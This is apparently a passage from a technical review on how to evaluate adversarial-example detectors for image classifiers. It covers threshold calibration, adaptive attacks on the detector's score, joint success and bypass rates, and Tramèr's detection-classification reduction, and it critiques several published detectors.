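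More recent detectors have had mixed results against their own designers' attacks. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) presents a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Under an attack on both the classifier and the detector, robust accuracy was only 21–23% when the detector worked alone, at a false positive rate of 5%. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a much better result for a detector that checks whether the outputs of two models agree. Putting more weight on consistency in the attack made the outputs more consistent, but the AUC was still 0.95 at a weight of 0.995. No independent attack on this detector seems to have appeared yet, and the four detectors that were broken in 2021 had also done well in their designers' tests.

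## How to test such a detector

Detectors that caught nearly every ordinary attack have repeatedly failed when someone attacked them directly. A convincing test therefore fixes the false positive rate, tries a range of ordinary attacks, and then attacks the detector itself. Two recent detectors illustrate most of these steps: the layer-inconsistency detector from *A Few Large Shifts*, and the verifier from *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), a second network trained to check the classifier's answers.

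### Fix the false positive rate

Any detector can catch more attacks by raising more false alarms, so the tester should choose the false positive rate before measuring anything else. The tester should then set the threshold using clean images the detector was not trained on, and check the resulting rate on a separate set of clean images.

*A Few Large Shifts* uses a simple rule to set the threshold. The tester sorts the scores of n clean calibration images from lowest to highest. For a target false positive rate α, the threshold is the score in position

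k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If future clean images come from the same source as the calibration images, the chance that one of them scores above the threshold is at most α. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 5%, the threshold is the 951st lowest score. With 50 images and α = 1.5%, the threshold would have to be the 51st lowest score, which doesn't exist, so guaranteeing that rate requires at least 66 images.

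The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a single small set can give a rate far from the target. Over repeated draws of the calibration set with a 5% target, the actual rate had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points with 100 images, 0.6 with 1,000 and 0.25 with 2,500.

The ordinary images a detector receives can change after the defender sets its threshold. A threshold set on normal CIFAR-10 images gave false alarms on 5.2% of images with altered brightness, 35.0% of noisy images and 78.8% of pixelated ones. Setting a new threshold on each kind of image brought all the rates back to about 5%. Gradient consistency also needs testing on altered images, since on the Swin Transformer it flagged uniform noise five times as often as clean images.

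A tester can apply this rule to the SVMs' scores instead of adjusting the weight on clean images. That would also show whether the ResNet-18 SVMs for 2/255 and 4/255, which flagged almost nothing, can separate clean and attacked images. When all four SVMs run together, the tester calibrates the highest of the four scores, because one positive output is enough for an alarm.

### Vary the ordinary attacks

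Attacks that ignore the detector are the easiest to run, and Carlini and Wagner found that many detectors missed even these. Tests should cover several perturbation sizes, step counts, norms and losses. Gradient consistency catches most 100-step attacks at 16/255 but misses most five-step ones, so more steps do not always make a test harder.

Testing at only one attack budget can also mislead. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* combines two scores. The first measures how badly the network's final features predict its earlier ones, and the second measures how much the output changes under small transformations of the image. As the attack budget grows, the first score generally separates clean and attacked images better, while the second often does worse.

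A detector's results under different norms can be compared only if the attack budgets are comparable. One way to match them is to raise the L2 budget until the attack defeats the classifier. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.74% at an L2 budget of 0.3 and to 0.00% at 0.6. *A Few Large Shifts* tests the detector at 0.6 and reports an AUC of 0.981, compared with 0.995 under L∞. A test at 0.3 would have been more demanding, because those attacks are half the size and almost as successful.

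### Count only attacks that fool the classifier

An attack should count as successful only if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector misses the attack. The tester starts with images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. The joint success rate is the share of these images on which the attack succeeds.

Suppose three attacks each start with 1,000 such images:

| Main aim of the attack | Misclassified | Misclassified and undetected | Share of misclassified images undetected | Joint success rate |
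|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool the classifier | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 800 | 400 | 50% | 40% |
| Evade the detector | 200 | 180 | 90% | 18% |

When the third attack fools the classifier, it evades the detector more often than the other attacks do, but it does the least damage. A tester who reported only the fourth column would mistake it for the worst case.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep 1,000 successful attacks for each test, 100 per target class, and check that every image stays within the budget. Between 96.4% and nearly 100% of their attacks fooled the classifier, so the share of these successful attacks that evades the detector is close to the joint success rate.

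Zhou and Patel's detection rates include failed attacks, which are most common at small budgets.

### Attack the detector's own score

The attacker now knows the detector and tries to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the score that triggers the alarm. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did this to four simple detectors and to their verifier, each time using the detector's own score. The simple detectors look at the classifier's highest probability, an "energy" computed from all its logits, the distance of its internal features from those of clean images, or a logistic regression on its internal activations. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 classifier:

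| Detector | Attack | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false positives | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | PGD, L∞ | 0.027 | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Energy | PGD, L∞ | 0.019 | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Feature distance | PGD, L∞ | 0.006 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Activation regression | PGD, L∞ | 0.030 | 0.0% | 98.0% |
| Verifier | PGD, L∞ | 0.791 | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| Verifier | Carlini–Wagner style, L2 | 0.645 | 2.7% | 95.6% |

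The bypass rate is the share of successful attacks that the detector accepts. An AUC of 0.006 means the attacked image looked more normal to the detector than the clean one in 99.4% of random pairs. Flagging images that look too normal would catch these particular attacks, but an attacker who knew that rule could stop before the score fell that low.

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, a seven-step PGD attack looks for images that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class and that the verifier also gets wrong. The verifier then learns to give these images their original labels. In use, its alarm score is

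1 − (the verifier's probability for the classifier's predicted class).

If an attack makes the classifier call a cat a dog and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8.

The adaptive training accounts for nearly all of the verifier's resistance. Without it, the AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.010 and the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also made the training attacks imitate the internal activations of the target class. This improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but not its detection, since the average AUC was higher (0.832) and the bypass rate lower (51.1%) without the imitation.

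The attack should target the score that triggers the alarm. When the attack in *A Few Large Shifts* lowered the combined score, 68.5% of images were still either correctly classified or detected, at a false positive rate of 50%. When it lowered only one of the two component scores, 72–73% were. For gradient consistency, the equivalent target is the highest of the four SVM scores. An attack on the norm of the ARC matrix, which Zhou and Patel describe, would be a less direct test.

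The tester should also try several ways of balancing the two goals. The orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues doesn't need a weight, but it isn't always stronger. Against the combined score, at a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, it left 33.7% of images safe, while a weighted attack using the best of three weights left only 20.7%.

### Check that the attack works

A detector can do well in an adaptive test because it is robust or because the attack is weak. Even an attack that fools the classifier may be bad at lowering the detector's score, so a useful control is to run the same attack on a similar detector that ought to fail. For example, the verifier without adaptive training had an AUC of 0.010, so the attack can defeat a detector of that design.

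*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), from the same laboratory, describes a second detector, which uses internal features and is reused when the defender replaces the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained it on ordinary PGD images, then attacked the classifier and the detector together, giving both losses equal weight. The classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 9.0%, but the detector's average AUC was still 0.877.

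That result is surprising, since the activation regression and the verifier without adaptive training both failed under direct attack. It is also suspicious that the average AUC was higher for a 100-step attack (0.912) than for a one-step attack (0.836), since extra steps should make the detector easier to evade. Perhaps the longer attack mostly optimized against the classifier, in which case a different weight might work much better. The study reports no bypass rate and tests only L∞ attacks.

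*A Few Large Shifts* shows how to check whether the attacker's two goals, fooling the classifier and lowering the detector's score, conflict. For each image, the tester computes a gradient for each goal and takes the cosine between them. A negative cosine means that a small step straight towards one goal works against the other. On 1,000 successful PGD images, the cosine between the classifier's gradient and that of the feature-prediction score had a median of −0.762 and was negative for 99.8% of the images. For the output-change score, the median was 0.088, so the goals did not consistently conflict.

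A conflict slows the attacker but need not stop the attack. If both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is c, a small step halfway between the two directions makes progress on each goal at

√((1 + c) / 2)

times the rate of a step aimed at that goal alone. For c = 0 this is 0.71, and for c = −0.762 it is still 0.35. Progress on both goals becomes impossible only at c = −1. This helps explain how the weighted attack could succeed on most images despite the conflict.

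The cosine also depends on where the tester measures it. On clean images, the median cosine for the classifier and the feature-prediction score was only −0.031, so the strong conflict appears after PGD has moved the image. An attack that targets the detector from the start may take a different path.

This check works directly on a gradient-consistency detector only if the model has smooth activations, as the Swin Transformer does. The detector has no usable gradient on the ResNets, so the tester would need an attack that works without one.

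A test with a gradient-free attack has to let the attack query the detector as well as the classifier. *A Few Large Shifts* tests its detector with SimBA, which changes an image by trial and error. With 1,000 queries per image, SimBA reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.5%, while the classifier and detector together handled 97.6% of the images correctly. But SimBA had no access to the detector's score, so the test shows that the detector catches this attack but gives little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who uses trial and error to evade it.

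The attack should always succeed if the perturbation budget is large enough, because the attacker could then replace the image with a clean one from another class that the detector accepts. If the success rate stays low as the budget grows, the attack is probably flawed.

### Report the bypass rate

The verifier's results under L∞ attacks depend heavily on the metric. Its AUC was 0.791, which seems fairly good, but it let 57.2% of successful attacks through and caught only 21.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. The detection and bypass rates in the table do not add up to 100%, presumably because the bypass rate uses a separate threshold for each predicted class.

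Under the L2 attack, the AUC is still above 0.5, but at a false positive rate of 5% the verifier detects only 2.7% of attacked images. Flagging images at random would detect about 5% of them at the same false positive rate.

The L2 result may depend as much on the size of the changes as on the norm. The verifier was trained on changes of up to 8/255 per value, which have an L2 length of at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10, while the L2 attack could reach 3.0. On STL-10, whose images are originally 96 × 96 pixels, the same L∞ budget allows an L2 length of up to 5.2. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the images at that size, the L2 attack was smaller than some of the training attacks. The L2 attack's bypass rate there was 37.6%, lower than the 51.3% for L∞ PGD.

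A bypass rate also needs a margin of error. With a rate near 57%, the 95% margin is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 successful attacks and about 10 for 100. The training also needs to be repeated, because the verifier's bypass rate had a standard deviation of 3.0 points across three training runs.

### What a robust detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides a way to judge a strong claim without running an attack. It proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, although the classifier may take far too long to run.

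The classifier receives an image that someone may have changed by up to ε/2. It searches every image within ε/2 of this input for one that the detector accepts, and returns the original model's label for that image. This gives the right answer for two reasons:

1. The search always finds something. The clean original is within ε/2 of the input, and the detector accepts it unless it raises a false alarm.
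2. Whatever the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the clean original. A detector robust at ε accepts an image that close only if the model labels it correctly.

Suppose ε is 8 brightness steps and the attacker changes a single pixel value from 100 to 104. The search covers 100 to 108, and all of these values are within 8 steps of the original. The classifier is impractical because it has to search thousands of pixel values at once.

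The proof lets researchers compare a detector with the best robust classifiers. If the detector's claimed performance implies a classifier far better than any yet built, the claim is probably false. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied robustness far beyond the state of the art. This is a good reason to look for a stronger attack, although the claims could still be true because such a slow classifier might exist.

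The verifier easily passes this test. It stops about 43% of successful L∞ attacks at 8/255, which implies a classifier with at most about 43% accuracy at 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* keep 64% accuracy at 8/255, twice that perturbation size. The verifier's training is a form of adversarial training, so its partial success fits the idea that robust detection and robust classification are closely related.

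*A Few Large Shifts* makes a stronger claim for its detector combined with an adversarially trained classifier. Of the images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, the combination reportedly handles 93.3–93.6% correctly under the weighted attack at 8/255. After allowing for 5% false alarms, this implies that a classifier exists that is right on at least 88% of the same images at 4/255. Other tests with adversarially trained classifiers gave 75–83%. The higher figure needs to be tested with an independent attack before anyone relies on it.

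The gradient-consistency detector caught 79.2% of BIM attacks on ResNet-18 at 16/255. If BIM were the strongest possible attack, this would imply a classifier with roughly 71% accuracy at 8/255, after subtracting false alarms and assuming a 7% error rate on clean images. That would beat the 64% in *VanillaBench* with an ordinary network and a detector trained on 50 clean images. The 79.2% is therefore not a plausible measure of robustness to all attacks, and Zhou and Patel do not claim that it is.

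### The published evidence on gradient consistency

Zhou and Patel's experiments meet the parts of this protocol that concern ordinary attacks much better than the parts that concern adaptive ones:

| Step | What Zhou and Patel report | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the false positive rate on held-out clean images | Rates on 10,000 CIFAR-10 and 512 ImageNet test images, but no separate set for tuning the SVM weights | Partly |
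| Vary budget, steps, norm and loss | Four budgets, two norms and several losses on three models; step counts only for BIM on ResNet-18 at 16/255 | Mostly |
| Count only attacks that fool the classifier | Detection rates include failed attacks, with the classifier's accuracy alongside | No |
| Attack the detector's own score | Two attacks borrowed from work on other detectors; the direct attack is only described | No |
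| Check that the attack works | Accuracy shows that most attacks fool the classifier; no check of an attack on the detector's score | Partly |
| Report the bypass rate | Not reported, though the figures allow exact values or ranges in some cases | No |

Anyone with the original results for each image could fill the third and sixth gaps without running new attacks, by counting the images that were both misclassified and undetected.

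The missing adaptive test would be feasible on a model with ten classes. A Swin Transformer retrained on CIFAR-10 would be a good first target because its activations are smooth. At the 136 seconds per image estimated for ResNet-18, attacking 100 images with three different weights would take about 11 hours on Zhou and Patel's graphics card, and somewhat longer if the transformer is larger.
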